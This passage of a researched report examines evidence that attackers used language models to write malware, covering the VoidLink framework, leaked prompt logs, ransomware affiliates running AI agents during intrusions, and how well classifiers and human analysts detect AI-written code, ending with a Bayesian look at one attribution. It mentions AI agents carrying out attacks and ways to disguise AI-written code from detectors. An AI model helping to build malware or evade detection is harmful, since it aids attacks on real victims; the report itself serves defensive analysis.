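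The evidence for a single developer is less direct. The three teams turned out to be part of an AI-written plan, so they are no longer evidence of a large group, but two or three people could still have shared the work. Check Point Research said in January that a single developer was "likely", but by March its *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) had dropped the qualifier.

### 88,000 lines in a week

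A test report dated 4 December, a week after the earliest plan, described VoidLink as working and more than 88,000 lines long, which is over 12,000 lines a day. Unlike FunkSec's count of builds, this figure measures the amount of code. One person could hardly write that much by hand in a week, so the realistic alternatives to an LLM are copying existing code and using a large team.

Some of the lines may have been copied. The project started from existing code, although Check Point Research believes all of it was later replaced. The line count also comes from the project's own documents, which a model probably wrote and which describe teams that didn't exist. Check Point Research had the source code but doesn't say whether it counted the lines itself, or whether the total includes libraries and automatically generated files.

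The date is better supported than the line count, because somebody had submitted a compiled version to VirusTotal by then, and VirusTotal records when it receives a file. The starting date is less certain, since the architecture document and the original code must have existed before the assistant could use them.

The March digest goes further and says that work which would normally have taken three teams 30 weeks took less than one. This comparison is unreliable because the 30 weeks come from an AI-written schedule, and nobody measured how long human programmers would have needed. The whole plan was also not complete after a week. Check Point Research saw new components appear later, and its first report in January described a feature for passing messages between infected machines as not fully implemented. The records support the narrower claim that a large working program existed about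 a week after the planning began.

### Repeating the workflow

Check Point Research also tested whether a model could produce similar code from the recovered documents. Its analysts gave them to a model in the ordinary version of TRAE and had it build the framework in sprints, short blocks of planned work that each ended with tests the code had to pass. The model gradually produced code that "resembled the actual source code of VoidLink in structure and content".

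The test shows that the suspected method works. If the model had failed to build anything like VoidLink from the malware's own plans, Check Point Research's account would have looked much less likely. The analysts also found that the results were fairly reproducible, because the detailed specifications left the model little room for interpretation.

However, this also makes the resemblance hard to interpret. The specifications prescribed the structure, the features and even the file headers, so a human team working from them would probably have produced similar code too. The analysts don't give a similarity score, name the model or say how long it took. They also started from the finished documents, so they didn't test whether a model could have planned VoidLink from the developer's first instructions.

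Comparing choices that the specifications left open, such as the wording of log messages or the names in sample data, would have been more informative. If several models tended to make the same choices as VoidLink's author, and human programmers given the same documents didn't, the resemblance would be much stronger evidence that a model wrote the code.

### Signs in the compiled program

Check Point Research wrote in its March digest that AI's involvement in VoidLink "was invisible" until the developer's mistake exposed it. It advised analysts to assume that AI helped develop malware even when they see no sign of it.

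Its own analysts had missed the AI authorship, but another company had found signs of it. Sysdig's *VoidLink threat analysis* (2026) came out on 16 January, four days before the account of the exposed directory, and estimated a 70–80% probability that the developer had used AI assistance. Sysdig worked from the malware itself. Most of it was compiled, but one variant carried its rootkit's source code so that it could compile the rootkit on the victim's machine.

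In *VoidLink*, an analysis for the security company Ontinue, Downing later found further signs in the compiled implant, the part that runs on a victim's machine. Check Point Research had listed this file in its first report, so the signs had been available to its analysts from the start.

| Sign | Reported by | A possible human explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debug messages with the same format in every module | Sysdig | All the modules share one logging routine |
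| "John Doe" in sample data | Sysdig | Programmers often use the name as a placeholder |
| "_v3" at the end of component names | Sysdig | The components belong to a third version |
| Response templates that fill in every possible field | Sysdig | The developer copied them from documentation |
| Start-up phases numbered up to 8, with no 7 and two 5s | Downing | Somebody removed one step and added another |
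| Rows of equals signs in messages | Downing | The rows make a long log easier to read |

None of these signs is as specific as a chatbot's citation marker. The "_v3" names are especially weak evidence. Check Point Research's list of plugins contains both a "hello_plugin" and a "hello_plugin_v3", so the suffix may mark a real new version. The faulty phase numbers are more interesting. Downing attributes them to separate prompts, with nobody checking that each answer continued from the last. Working with an LLM in pieces could easily produce such errors, though people also forget to renumber lists.

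Sysdig found a similar inconsistency but didn't count it as a sign of AI. VoidLink's rootkit accepts commands both from the infected machine and over the network, and the command numbers for hiding a port and hiding a process are swapped between the two. Sysdig inferred that the two pieces of code had developed separately. The exposed directory had a folder for a registry of command codes, the usual way to prevent such a mix-up. So either this part of the rootkit wasn't in the registry or the code didn't follow the plan as closely as Check Point Research's comparison suggests.

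VoidLink is a partial exception to Mühr's expectation that compiled LLM-written malware will be hard to recognise, because log messages and plugin names survive compiling. But the samples were early builds, and many still contained debugging information that developers normally remove before release. Downing treats the leftover logging as a sign that an AI wrote the code and nobody cleaned it up, since professional malware developers would have removed it. If the samples were unfinished, as Check Point Research thought, a professional might not have removed it yet, and a finished version could have had far fewer signs of AI authorship.

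Sysdig was right that AI was involved but seems to have underestimated how much. It thought the most likely author was a skilled Chinese-speaking developer who supplied the architecture and used AI for routine parts such as logging and templates, partly because the rootkit's source code had precise Chinese comments and showed expert knowledge of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The exposed directory weakens this reasoning because the assistant's planning documents were also in Chinese, so the model could have written the comments. Sysdig also had nothing else by the developer to compare with the comments, unlike the analysts who studied FunkSec.

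The case therefore supports a more modest lesson than the one Check Point Research drew. Analysts can find signs of an LLM in sophisticated compiled malware, but they can also miss them, and the signs don't reliably show how much of the code the LLM wrote. Assuming AI involvement in every program would have avoided the company's first mistake, but that assumption isn't evidence about any particular program.

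### A second leak

Elastic Security Labs' *Illuminating VoidLink* examines a separate collection of source code, compiled programs and scripts for VoidLink's rootkit. Elastic attributes the collection to the same developer because of the Chinese comments and the use of Alibaba Cloud servers. A more specific link is a comment about which module hides connections from a Linux network tool. It appears both in the collection and in the source code that Sysdig found inside the malware.

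The source files record smaller steps than the sprint plans do. One rootkit file begins with a list of changes in five phases, covering security fixes, stealth, compatibility, stability and defences. Each fix in the code has a matching number, such as 2.1 for the first fix in phase 2. Elastic thinks the phases correspond to successive requests to a model. It also cites a comment explaining a three-line loop that any experienced kernel programmer would understand, and decorative lines of the same style in every source file. Together, the three traits look a lot like a chatbot's work, though human developers keep change lists too.

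Another folder contains ten successive versions of the program that hides network connections. Some have comments that list one approach after another, which Elastic compares to a model reasoning about a problem. Somebody apparently ran the code on real systems, found that it failed and asked for another attempt. There were also copies compiled for specific versions of the Linux kernel. Elastic concludes that a person set the requirements and did the testing, while the LLM wrote the first versions and the fixes.

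This is compatible with Check Point Research's "almost entirely" if the phrase refers to writing the code, since a person can contribute a great deal to a program without writing much of it. VoidLink would still count as AI-generated malware.

Elastic's analysts already knew about Check Point Research's finding, so they may have been more inclined to see signs of an LLM. Their source files are new evidence, but their judgement is less independent than Sysdig's.

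The development files show that VoidLink worked and that somebody tested it, but they are weak evidence of an attack. Elastic infers that attackers had used it against real targets, partly because the examples in a control script contain two real internet addresses. But Elastic lists both addresses as belonging to the operator, and Sysdig and Downing identified one of them as VoidLink's own command server, so the examples could come from the developer's tests. Check Point Research had seen no infections when it first wrote about VoidLink on 13 January.

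### Prompt logs from attackers' machines

VoidLink's records concern one project, but Cisco Talos, the threat intelligence group of the network equipment company Cisco, has collected records from many attackers. Coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini leave logs of a user's prompts, in order, on the machine where they are used. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), Talos found the files because attackers had accidentally exposed them online.

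Biasini calls the collection of logs "a significant corpus", but neither Axios nor Talos's newsletter gives a number. Biasini sorts the activity into three kinds: writing malicious software, expanding criminal operations and looking for security flaws. The last group includes people pursuing bug bounties, which companies pay for reports of flaws, so a log full of questions about breaking into software may not come from a criminal.

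The main finding on malware writing is that the user's skill makes a large difference. Biasini reports that unsophisticated users could build malicious programs that technically worked but did little, and that they struggled to improve them. More advanced users got complex and capable code. The Cisco Talos newsletter *Why metaphor may dictate your security strategy* describes the novices' malware as buggy.

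Marcus Hutchins had reported much the same from his own experiments, but Talos observed it in attackers' actual work. Some attackers used leading commercial tools and still produced poor malware, which is another reason not to infer from Slopoly's mediocrity that a weak model wrote it.

Some of these users were probably paying customers. The newsletter mentions a Talos podcast about the logs called "I pay you $200 a month!", a title apparently taken from an attacker's complaint to a model. Mühr expects most criminals to use free services or their own models, and the collection doesn't refute this because it covers only people whose tools left logs that researchers could find. Someone who copied code from a chatbot in a web browser might leave no log, and a careful attacker would be less likely to expose one. The collection is good evidence that attackers use LLMs to write malware, but it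 can't show what share of malware they write this way.

One case links AI-assisted development to an actual attack. A French-speaking hacker used an AI tool to turn public information about React2Shell, the flaw that Darktrace's honeypot script also exploited, into an automated system for stealing login details. Axios reports that the hacker scanned 9,180 machines and took login details and source code from 54 of them, or about 0.6%.

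Cisco assumes that this person was a novice or intermediate software developer. The case is an exception to the general pattern, because limited skill didn't prevent a working attack. The evidence also goes further than in Darktrace's case, because Talos could connect the use of AI to both the tool and its results.

### 8,257 messages from ransomware affiliates

In October 2026, the security company SOCRadar reported a find that involved ransomware more directly. Its *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware* (2026) describes AI systems used by affiliates of two ransomware groups. Affiliates carry out attacks with ransomware that someone else develops. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) reports 8,257 messages from 133 sessions in one exposed directory, an average of 62 per session. The total may include the model's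 replies as well as the operators' requests.

Most of the reported activity involved carrying out attacks, not writing malware. A human operator prompted the AI about a particular victim and reviewed each step. The AI did the work through OpenCode, a coding agent, using commercial models. The affiliates also used AI to keep track of victims, stolen passwords and the progress of their campaigns. They targeted an estimated 62 organisations.

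*INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the exposed servers also held 46 builds of encryptors, the programs that lock a victim's files. Finding them on the same servers as the AI chats doesn't show that AI wrote them, because affiliates normally get their encryptors from the group that develops the ransomware. The chats would be evidence of AI authorship only if they contained the encryptors' code or discussed how to write it. The affiliates' attack framework, Phantom, relies on an AI agent while it runs, but that doesn't mean AI wrote the framework.

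These records separate planned attacks from real ones better than VoidLink's do. The Hacker News lists seven software flaws from the operators' records, three of which attackers had actively exploited. For a fourth, the affiliates had prepared an attack, but SOCRadar couldn't confirm a break-in. For the other three, the affiliates are listed only as having "developed" an exploit or "developed or referenced" one. An analyst who saw only the code might have assumed that the affiliates had used all of it.

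The operators' logs also record mixed results against security software in large organisations. They are more believable than FunkSec's public boasts because the affiliates wrote them for their own use and had little reason to invent failures. But a log can still be wrong about what happened on a victim's machine, especially if an AI agent wrote the entry. Confirmation has to come from the victim's systems or the stolen data.

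### Which model, and which group

Development records can also leave the model unidentified. Check Point Research doesn't say which model VoidLink's developer used with TRAE, a coding tool. The Hacker News doesn't name the models the ransomware affiliates used through OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models. A complete log would often include the model's name, but a plan or a piece of code copied from the conversation usually wouldn't.

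An AI company could check its records for the same conversation, but the account might not belong to the attacker. Cisco told Axios that some of the people in its study appeared to be using compromised business accounts, in which case the account name would identify another victim.

The group behind VoidLink is the least certain part of that case. Check Point Research could say only that the developers seemed to have links to China and that their exact affiliation was unclear. With Slopoly, by contrast, X-Force had good evidence for the group but no prompts, plans or chat logs from whoever wrote the script.

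## How well software can tell AI-written code from human code

Investigators without prompts, plans or chat logs usually have to judge authorship from the code alone, and they rarely find out whether they were right. Academic researchers can count mistakes because they start with code whose author they already know, though most test software rather than human judges.

### How a classifier learns

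A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories. To build one for this task, researchers collect thousands of files labelled "human" or "AI". The human files usually come from public projects or programming contests, and the AI files from models given similar tasks. The software turns each file into numbers. Simple methods count words, short phrases or structures such as loops, while more elaborate ones use a small language model already trained on code. Training adjusts the classifier until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. The researchers then test it on files not used in training.

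The classifier can use any difference that separates the training files, even one unrelated to who wrote the code. If the human examples are mostly contest solutions, it may learn to recognize contest solutions. It will then do well on test files from the same source and badly on other human code.

The labels can also be wrong, because a developer can publish an AI agent's work under their own name. *AgenTag* (2026), a study of coding agents, warns that this contaminates many "human" labels. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) reduces the problem by taking its human examples from before the first sign of AI use in each project.

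Many studies report an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged files that really are AI-written) with recall (the share of AI-written files that the classifier flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each category, so a classifier can't do well just by always giving the most common answer. A perfect score is 1.

### Unfamiliar languages and kinds of code

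Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026), in *AICD Bench*, assembled about two million code samples from human programmers and 77 models, in nine programming languages. For the human-or-AI test, they trained classifiers on 500,000 samples of Python, Java and C++, all of them solutions to self-contained programming problems. The million test samples added other languages, as well as research code and general-purpose software. The average macro F1 scores were:

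| | Familiar kind of code | Unfamiliar kind of code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar language | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| Unfamiliar language | 0.42 | 0.21 |

These averages include several classifiers that barely worked, so the best ones scored above 0.63 on familiar code. A new kind of code lowered scores even more than a new language did. Orel and colleagues point out that contest solutions are usually short with few comments, while research code often has long explanations. A PowerShell backdoor would be both a new language and a new kind of code for these classifiers.

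Over the whole test, the best trained classifier, a simple one based on word counts, scored 0.43, which is below the 0.46 expected from random guessing. Six other simple classifiers all scored exactly 0.18, probably because each gave every file the same label. The published scores for guessing imply that about 22% of the test files were in the rarer category, apparently the AI-written one, and labeling every file AI-written would then score 0.18.

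Orel and colleagues found that no AI-written file fooled every classifier, and suggest that detectors therefore identify AI-written code effectively. The finding is weaker evidence for this if some classifiers called everything AI-written, because no AI-written file could have fooled those classifiers.

Every classifier wrongly flagged certain human-written files as AI-generated. The researchers read examples and found no wordy comments, repetition or odd names to explain the mistake. They also analysed which features influenced the classifiers. In unfamiliar code, comment markers and words such as "summary" often pushed the classifiers wrongly towards an AI label. This is a reason to be cautious about relying on comments, one of the traits IBM X-Force cited for Slopoly.

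Trained classifiers may not be the best way to tell AI-written code from human code. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model from 2025 with no specific training for this task, scored 0.62 on a 5% sample of the test when asked to reason step by step. Newer models might do better.

SemEval, a series of competitions in language technology, set a similar challenge in 2026. About 457,000 of its 500,000 training samples were in Python, according to *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026), and the test again included new languages and kinds of code. The entries varied a lot:

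- Chauhan and Nur (2026), in *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, report a macro F1 of 0.993 on familiar code and 0.845 on the test. Their classifier still flagged 24% of the human code as AI-written. Their figures don't quite fit together, since the results for each category imply an accuracy of about 85% and the paper gives 89%.
- Subhiksha G, Sanjai M and colleagues (2026), in *Team Duo at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, saw F1 fall from 0.9935 to 0.3532. Their classifier caught 88% of the AI-written files, but only 22% of the files it flagged were AI-written. If AI wrote about 22% of the test files, as it apparently did in AICD Bench, a flagged file was no more likely to be AI-written than one picked at random.
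- Thenmozhi D., Adithya S and colleagues (2026) raised their macro F1 from 0.47 to 0.56 without further training, by adjusting how they turned scores into answers. Their method compares a file's score with the scores of many others, so it wouldn't help an analyst who has only one script.

Software can do better than these entries did. Skurla, Macko and Simko (2026) say in *mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13* that the top systems were well ahead of theirs.

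Some detectors rarely flag human code. *From Tokens to Files* (2026) reports a test on 19,445 files from before 2022, a kind of check that Arctic Wolf didn't report for its rules. With a strict cut-off, one detector had a false-positive rate of 0.55% overall, but 2.21% for C and 4.31% for Dart (11 of 255 files). An analyst would therefore need the rate for PowerShell, not the overall rate. A strict cut-off also normally lets more AI-written code through.

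Detectors can also have trouble with code from models they weren't trained on. *MultiAIGCD* (2025) describes classifiers trained on code from every model but one, then tested on code from that model. One classifier reached an F1 of 0.924 on code from GPT-4o, but the classifiers did worst on code from Llama and o3-mini. Nobody knows which model, if any, wrote Slopoly, so nobody can tell whether a given detector was trained on similar code.

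### Choosing from a list of models

The best results come from an easier task, identifying which LLM wrote a piece of code already known to be AI-generated. In *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer*, Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues (2025) made 4,000 programming tasks by filling 300 templates with different details, such as the number of items to sort. They had eight models write a total of 32,000 C programs for these tasks, then used 80% of the programs for training and the rest for testing. Their best classifier told GPT-4.1 from GPT-4o with 97.6% accuracy. With five models from different companies, its accuracy was 95.4%, compared with 20% for random guessing.

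Each template produced about 13 tasks, so the classifier had probably trained on close variants of the test tasks. The researchers report that it still recognised GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 with near-total confidence on new tasks, but they don't say how many programs they tested. In one example, a program that prints a single sentence, GPT-4o added two comments and GPT-4.1 added none. Even closely related models can have different commenting habits, so "extensive comments" are not a uniform sign of AI.

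Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*, extended this work to 20 models. Each model wrote ten versions of 250 programs for web servers, 50,000 in all. The researchers also altered the programs to see whether their classifier could still identify the model:

| Version of the code | Five GPT models | Ten models | Twenty models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
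| Original | 95.8% | 93.6% | 86.0% |
| Names shortened | 90.0% | 89.7% | 83.6% |
| Obfuscated, then partly restored | 89.9% | 89.8% | 79.9% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly higher accuracy for ten and twenty models, 94.6% and 88.5%, but the pattern is the same. The researchers also tested one of their five-model classifiers on 500 programs for entirely new tasks. Its accuracy fell by only one or two percentage points, which suggests that the models write code in recognisable ways.

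These tests are easier than an analyst's job because the right answer is always on a closed list of options. Neither list includes "human". The C classifier would name one of its five models even if the program came from a person or a sixth model. The researchers also had thousands of labelled programs from each candidate and used the same tasks for all of them, so differences between tasks couldn't distort the comparison. X-Force had only one script and no list of candidates, and it didn't know the prompt.

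Orel and colleagues made the task in AICD Bench more realistic by including human code and asking only which family of models had written the rest. Average macro F1 was 0.149 for models the classifiers had seen in training and 0.046 for new models from the same families. The best classifier recognised 99.6% of the human files but attributed only 7% of the DeepSeek files to the right family. In the C study, the figure for a single DeepSeek model was 90%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because AICD Bench covers several DeepSeek models and nine languages, but they suggest that attribution is much easier with a short list of candidate models.

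A classifier can also have high accuracy and still fail completely at this task. In the SemEval version, people wrote 88.4% of the samples. Chauhan and Nur trained a simple classifier that was 88.4% accurate because it labeled nearly every sample as human-written.

### Edited, mixed and compiled code

Removing comments from code makes it harder, but not impossible, to recognise which model wrote it. In the C study, it cut one classifier's accuracy on five models from 92.7% to 85.5%. Tihanyi and colleagues found that removing comments and spacing from JavaScript had almost the same effect as shortening names. They attribute the remaining accuracy to deeper features, such as how data moves through a program. However, they appear to have trained a separate classifier on each version of the code, so their results show that traces of the model survive editing, but not that a detector trained on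 unedited code could find them.

Detectors struggle more with code that has been deliberately disguised. For Droid, their earlier dataset, Orel and colleagues told models to "write like a human" and trained others on 157,000 pairs of human and AI answers to prefer the human style. Most existing detectors were almost useless on the resulting code, but adding a modest amount of it to their training largely solved the problem. *AgenTag* notes that a user could simply tell a coding agent, in its project file, to write in a plain, human style.

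People can also disguise their coding style. Bisztray and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Quiring, Maier and Rieck in which deliberate edits misled two leading tools for identifying human programmers in 99% of attempts. A year earlier, Simko, Zettlemoyer and Kohno had studied programmers' attempts to imitate one another's style. Someone could in principle imitate a chatbot's style, but nothing suggests that Slopoly's author did.

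Code with mixed authorship, which Slopoly may well have, is also hard to detect. AICD Bench includes a test with four categories: human, AI, mixed, and AI code made to look human. The mixed files were human code that an LLM had completed or rewritten. The best classifier had a macro F1 of 0.62. It labelled 39% of the mixed files correctly and 58% as fully AI-written. It also put 23% of the human files in one of the other three categories.

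Some of the mistakes on mixed files are debatable, because many came from a collection of human programs that a Llama model had rewritten from start to finish, and "AI-written" reasonably describes that text. But the result shows how easily software can mistake AI-assisted code for AI-generated code. A detector that judged each line separately would be more useful for cases like the KONNI backdoor, where one comment looks like a chatbot wrote it. *HybridCodeAuthorship* (2026) is a benchmark for this kind of detector.

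There is less evidence on compiled programs. Earlier research that Bisztray and colleagues reviewed found that some signs of a programmer's style survive compiling. Tools identified programmers less accurately from compiled code than from source code, but still far more often than chance. That research was about telling human programmers apart, so it neither confirms nor refutes Mühr's expectation that LLM-written programs will be hard to spot after compiling. There seems to be no comparable published test on LLM-written programs.

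### PowerShell and malware

There also appears to be no published test of whether software can tell AI-written PowerShell from human-written PowerShell, malicious or harmless. AICD Bench doesn't include PowerShell.

The closest study is by Pianese and colleagues, who trained fairly small models to write PowerShell malware from step-by-step descriptions of real scripts. They ran the real and generated scripts and compared the malicious events each triggered in Windows. The median overlap was 84.5%, and in 48.4% of cases the events matched completely, even though the text of the scripts often differed. Similar behaviour is to be expected, since the models worked from descriptions of the originals. The study doesn't test authorship, but it supports the point that watching Slopoly run would reveal little about whether a human or an AI wrote it.

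Its data could be used to begin an authorship test. The researchers collected 817 real scripts, removed the obfuscation and described what each one does. Others could ask several models to write scripts for the same purposes, then test whether a classifier can tell them from the real ones. They would first have to exclude any real scripts recent enough for an LLM to have written them. They should also use ordinary chatbots, because the models Pianese and colleagues trained on human-written malware may have picked up its style.

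### Judging code by eye

X-Force's analysts read the script and didn't report using a classifier. People have done poorly at this task in experiments. For *Distinguishing LLM-generated from Human-written Code by Contrastive Learning* (2024), Xu, Ni and colleagues showed 44 software developers 20 short functions each, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. The developers were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing, and called 42% of the human functions AI-written. However, the researchers had removed all comments, so the developers lacked one of the signs that X-Force used. The experiment also dates from 2023, when few people had much practice at recognising AI-written code.

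Comments didn't reliably distinguish AI-written code from human code in a more recent experiment. *BEAGLE* (2026) describes an AI system that imitates students learning to program. The researchers asked 71 people to distinguish its work from real students' work. One participant said "the comments give it away", but the real and simulated students commented in similar ways, and expert judges did no better than chance. This was a hard test because the system was built to make a learner's mistakes.

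Experts can also mistake tidy AI work for the work of a skilled human. In *The Perfection Paradox* (2026), only 3 of 16 experts identified an AI-written design for an API, the rules programs use to communicate. Several of the others cited its consistency and thorough coverage of unusual cases as evidence that an experienced human had designed it. Check Point Research's analysts at first made a similar mistake about VoidLink's documentation.

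X-Force's analysts had some advantages over the people in these experiments. They had a whole program with its comments, knew the group's other tools and had read a great deal of malware. The program's length probably wasn't a serious obstacle. When Chauhan and Nur cut each sample to 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), macro F1 on familiar code fell only from 0.993 to 0.946, and a complete backdoor should be much longer than 64 tokens.

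The experiments are most relevant to the four general traits in X-Force's case, such as comments and clear names. They suggest giving these traits little weight, partly because the same trait can suggest either an AI or a human author. In AICD Bench, comment markers often led classifiers to label human code as AI-written. Chauhan and Nur give an example of the opposite error, in which their classifier labeled heavily commented GPT-4 code as human because it resembled a tutorial.

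None of these experiments measured how often people and LLMs describe a program falsely, so they give little reason to trust X-Force's view of the word "polymorphic" more or less. They also don't provide an error rate for X-Force's judgement. The false-positive rates of 24% and 0.55% both come from software tested on harmless code in languages other than Slopoly's, and X-Force's analysts could do better or worse than either rate.

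## How much confidence the Slopoly evidence allows

Nobody has measured how often X-Force's analysts are right about AI authorship, so nobody can calculate a reliable probability that an LLM wrote Slopoly. A calculation with invented numbers still shows which assumptions affect the result most.

### From traits to a probability

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, is easiest to apply with odds. Odds compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false, so a probability of 25% means odds of 1 to 3. The rule is:

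posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds, set before considering the file's traits, come from the base rate, which is the share of comparable files that are AI-written. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often a trait appears in AI-written code than in human-written code. If 60% of AI-written scripts and 20% of human-written ones had extensive comments, comments would have a ratio of 3. A trait that is equally common in both has a ratio of 1 and isn't evidence either way, even if it seems typical of AI. The final probability is the posterior odds divided by the posterior odds plus 1.

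The ratios below are illustrative, since nobody has published measured ones for malicious PowerShell.

| Trait | Illustrative likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- |
| Extensive comments | 3 |
| Accurate variable names | 2 |
| Logging and error handling | 2 |
| Unused Jitter function | 1.3 |
| False description "polymorphic" | 3 |

The likelihood ratios for the traits multiply to about 47. With a base rate of 25%, the prior odds of AI authorship are 1 to 3, so the posterior odds are about 15.6 to 1, or a probability of 94%. None of the traits is strong evidence by itself, but together they seem to make AI authorship very probable.

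### Counting tidy code once

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the traits are independent among scripts by the same kind of author. For example, knowing that a human-written script has extensive comments would not help an analyst predict whether its variable names are clear. In practice, someone who comments a script extensively probably chooses clear names too.

Suppose that 20% of human-written scripts have extensive comments, 40% have accurate names, and 30% have thorough logging and error handling. If these traits were independent, only 2.4% of human-written scripts would have all three. But if the same careful programmers tend to do all three, the share might be 15%. If 60% of AI-written scripts have all three traits, the combined ratio is 60 ÷ 15, or 4, whereas multiplying the separate ratios would give 12.

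If tidy code counts for 4 in all, the total falls from about 47 to about 16. The table shows how this changes the probability that an LLM wrote the script.

| Base rate | Every trait counted separately | Tidy code counted once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 84% | 63% |
| 25% | 94% | 84% |
| 50% | 98% | 94% |

The remaining traits may overlap as well. A careless human could both leave a function unused and describe the script wrongly. The word "polymorphic" also appears in a comment, so a script with few comments would have been less likely to contain it. The ratio for that word should therefore come from comparing heavily commented scripts by LLMs with those by people, and it could be lower than 3. If it were 1.5, the probability would be 72% with a base rate of 25%, and 46% with a base rate of 10%, which would make a human author slightly more likely than an LLM.

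X-Force lists only traits that point towards an LLM. A full calculation would also include signs of AI that Slopoly seems to lack, such as emojis or a remark addressed to the user. If 30% of AI-written scripts and 2% of human-written ones contained at least one such sign, 70% and 98% would contain none, a ratio of about 0.7. That would reduce the 84% to 79%.

Allowing for AI-assisted scripts makes a bigger difference. Suppose that of 100 comparable scripts, 25 are AI-generated, 25 are AI-assisted and 50 are entirely human work. Suppose also that Slopoly's combination of traits is 16 times as common in AI-generated scripts as in entirely human ones, and 8 times as common in AI-assisted scripts. There is then about a 92% chance that a model had some part in the script, but only about a 62% chance that it wrote most of it. X-Force's claim that an LLM developed Slopoly is closer to saying that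 a model wrote most of the script.

### The base rate in early 2026

It isn't obvious which files to compare Slopoly with, but the most natural group is new scripts that established ransomware gangs were using in early 2026. The share of all malware written by LLMs would probably be too low an estimate of the chance that an LLM wrote Slopoly, because it counts old programs still in circulation, and a newly written script is more likely to come from an LLM.

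Published counts don't give the base rate, which is the share of malware reaching customers that is AI-written. Unit 42 found 12 of its 405 AI-linked samples, or 3%, on customers' machines, but the base rate also depends on how much other malware was there. Even if AI wrote all 12 samples, they would be half of the malware on those machines if the total was 24, and 0.1% if it was 12,000. Similarly, Arctic Wolf reported that 1.4% of suspected AI-assisted files had links to known attacks or attackers, which doesn't show what share of those attackers' files an AI helped to write.

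The rate was probably rising as well. Check Point Research wrote in its early-2026 digest that AI-assisted malware had "crossed the threshold from experimental to functional". It based this on VoidLink, which shows that such malware was possible by December 2025 but doesn't show how common it was. The rate from early 2026 is still the right one for judging Slopoly today, because later growth in AI-written malware can't make an older script more likely to be AI-written.

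The base rates of 10% and 25% are guesses, and nothing published rules out 5% or 50%. If we count tidy code only once, a base rate of 5% would give a 45% probability that Slopoly was AI-generated.

### Sophos's review of tagged cases

Counts of "AI incidents" are a poor substitute for a base rate because many of the labels are wrong. In *Fake AI, real malware*, the security company Sophos reviewed 86 customer cases from July 2025 to June 2026 that had been tagged as involving AI. Only 34, or about 40%, involved malicious activity connected with AI. In 25 others, security software had reacted to harmless AI tools for developers, and in the remaining 27 an AI keyword appeared only incidentally.

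In most of the genuine cases, attackers were using the names of products such as Claude to trick people into installing ordinary malicious programs, not using AI to write malware. The analysts added four cases from their own investigations, bringing the total to 38, and classed 35 of them as abuse of AI brands or products. In the other three, attackers had used AI as a tool or may have done so, and all three seem to be among the cases the analysts added. So apparently none of the 86 tags led to AI-written malware.

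The 60% of tags that failed in Sophos's review isn't an error rate for X-Force, because the tags covered any kind of AI involvement, while X-Force's analysts read a particular script and judged whether AI wrote it. Sophos also doesn't give the total number of cases it handled, so its review can't be used to calculate a base rate.

One of the three cases closely resembles Slopoly. In a ransomware attack that began through a SonicWall remote-access device, the attacker ran an encoded PowerShell command with a uniform structure and wordy comments describing each step. Another script had comments in Mandarin. Before encrypting anything, the attacker created a folder of dummy files in several formats to test whether files could be written. The analysts found this unusually methodical for a person. The ransomware then encrypted its own ransom note, so the victim couldn't read the demand.

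Sophos says this case had more signs of AI-generated tools than any other in its review, but it calls AI generation only "possible" and warns that the evidence is circumstantial. X-Force had no better evidence for Slopoly but used the stronger word "likely". The difference in wording may come from the two companies' habits rather than from the scripts.

Sophos also says that comments of any kind are rare in obfuscated malicious PowerShell. This supports a ratio above 1 for comments, but Slopoly wasn't obfuscated, so it should be compared with readable malicious scripts, where comments are probably more common.

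In another of the three cases, Sophos recovered the source code of a remote access trojan controlled through Slack, the workplace chat service. It also recovered a change history that listed an account named "claude" beside the developer's, so it didn't have to judge from style. With enough cases like this, researchers could measure how often each trait appears in AI-written malware, but they would still need a matching set of human-written malware to calculate the ratios.

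### What "likely" means

Some governments publish the probabilities that their intelligence analysts mean by words such as "likely". The US scale is in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive also known as ICD 203, issued by ODNI, the office that oversees the country's intelligence agencies. The UK scale, called the Probability Yardstick, is in the government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

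| Term | US scale | UK scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Likely or probable | 55–80% | About 55–75% |
| Very likely (US), highly likely (UK) | 80–95% | About 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | About 95% or more |

The UK yardstick explicitly covers past events and whether a statement is true, so it suits a question about who wrote a script. In the worked example, 63% would be "likely" on both scales, while 84% would need a stronger term. With a combined ratio of 16, base rates between about 7% and 20% give results in the US range for "likely".

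X-Force doesn't say it uses either scale and doesn't appear to have published its own. Some other security organisations do explain their terms. The Center for Internet Security's *Words of Estimative Probability, Analytic Confidences, and Structured Analytic Techniques* uses the US percentages. Sophos' *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language* defines high, moderate and low confidence.

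The UK government describes confidence as the soundness of the basis for a judgement, so an analyst can consider something likely while having little confidence in that estimate. X-Force gives no confidence level for Slopoly. Under Sophos's definitions, the published case would probably warrant moderate confidence at best, because it is plausible and comes from experienced analysts but nobody has corroborated it.

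ODNI also requires analysts to assess plausible alternative explanations and, where appropriate, say what evidence would change their judgement. X-Force comes closest to doing this when it notes that the builder may randomise each copy of Slopoly, but it doesn't say whether that weakens the evidence from the word "polymorphic".

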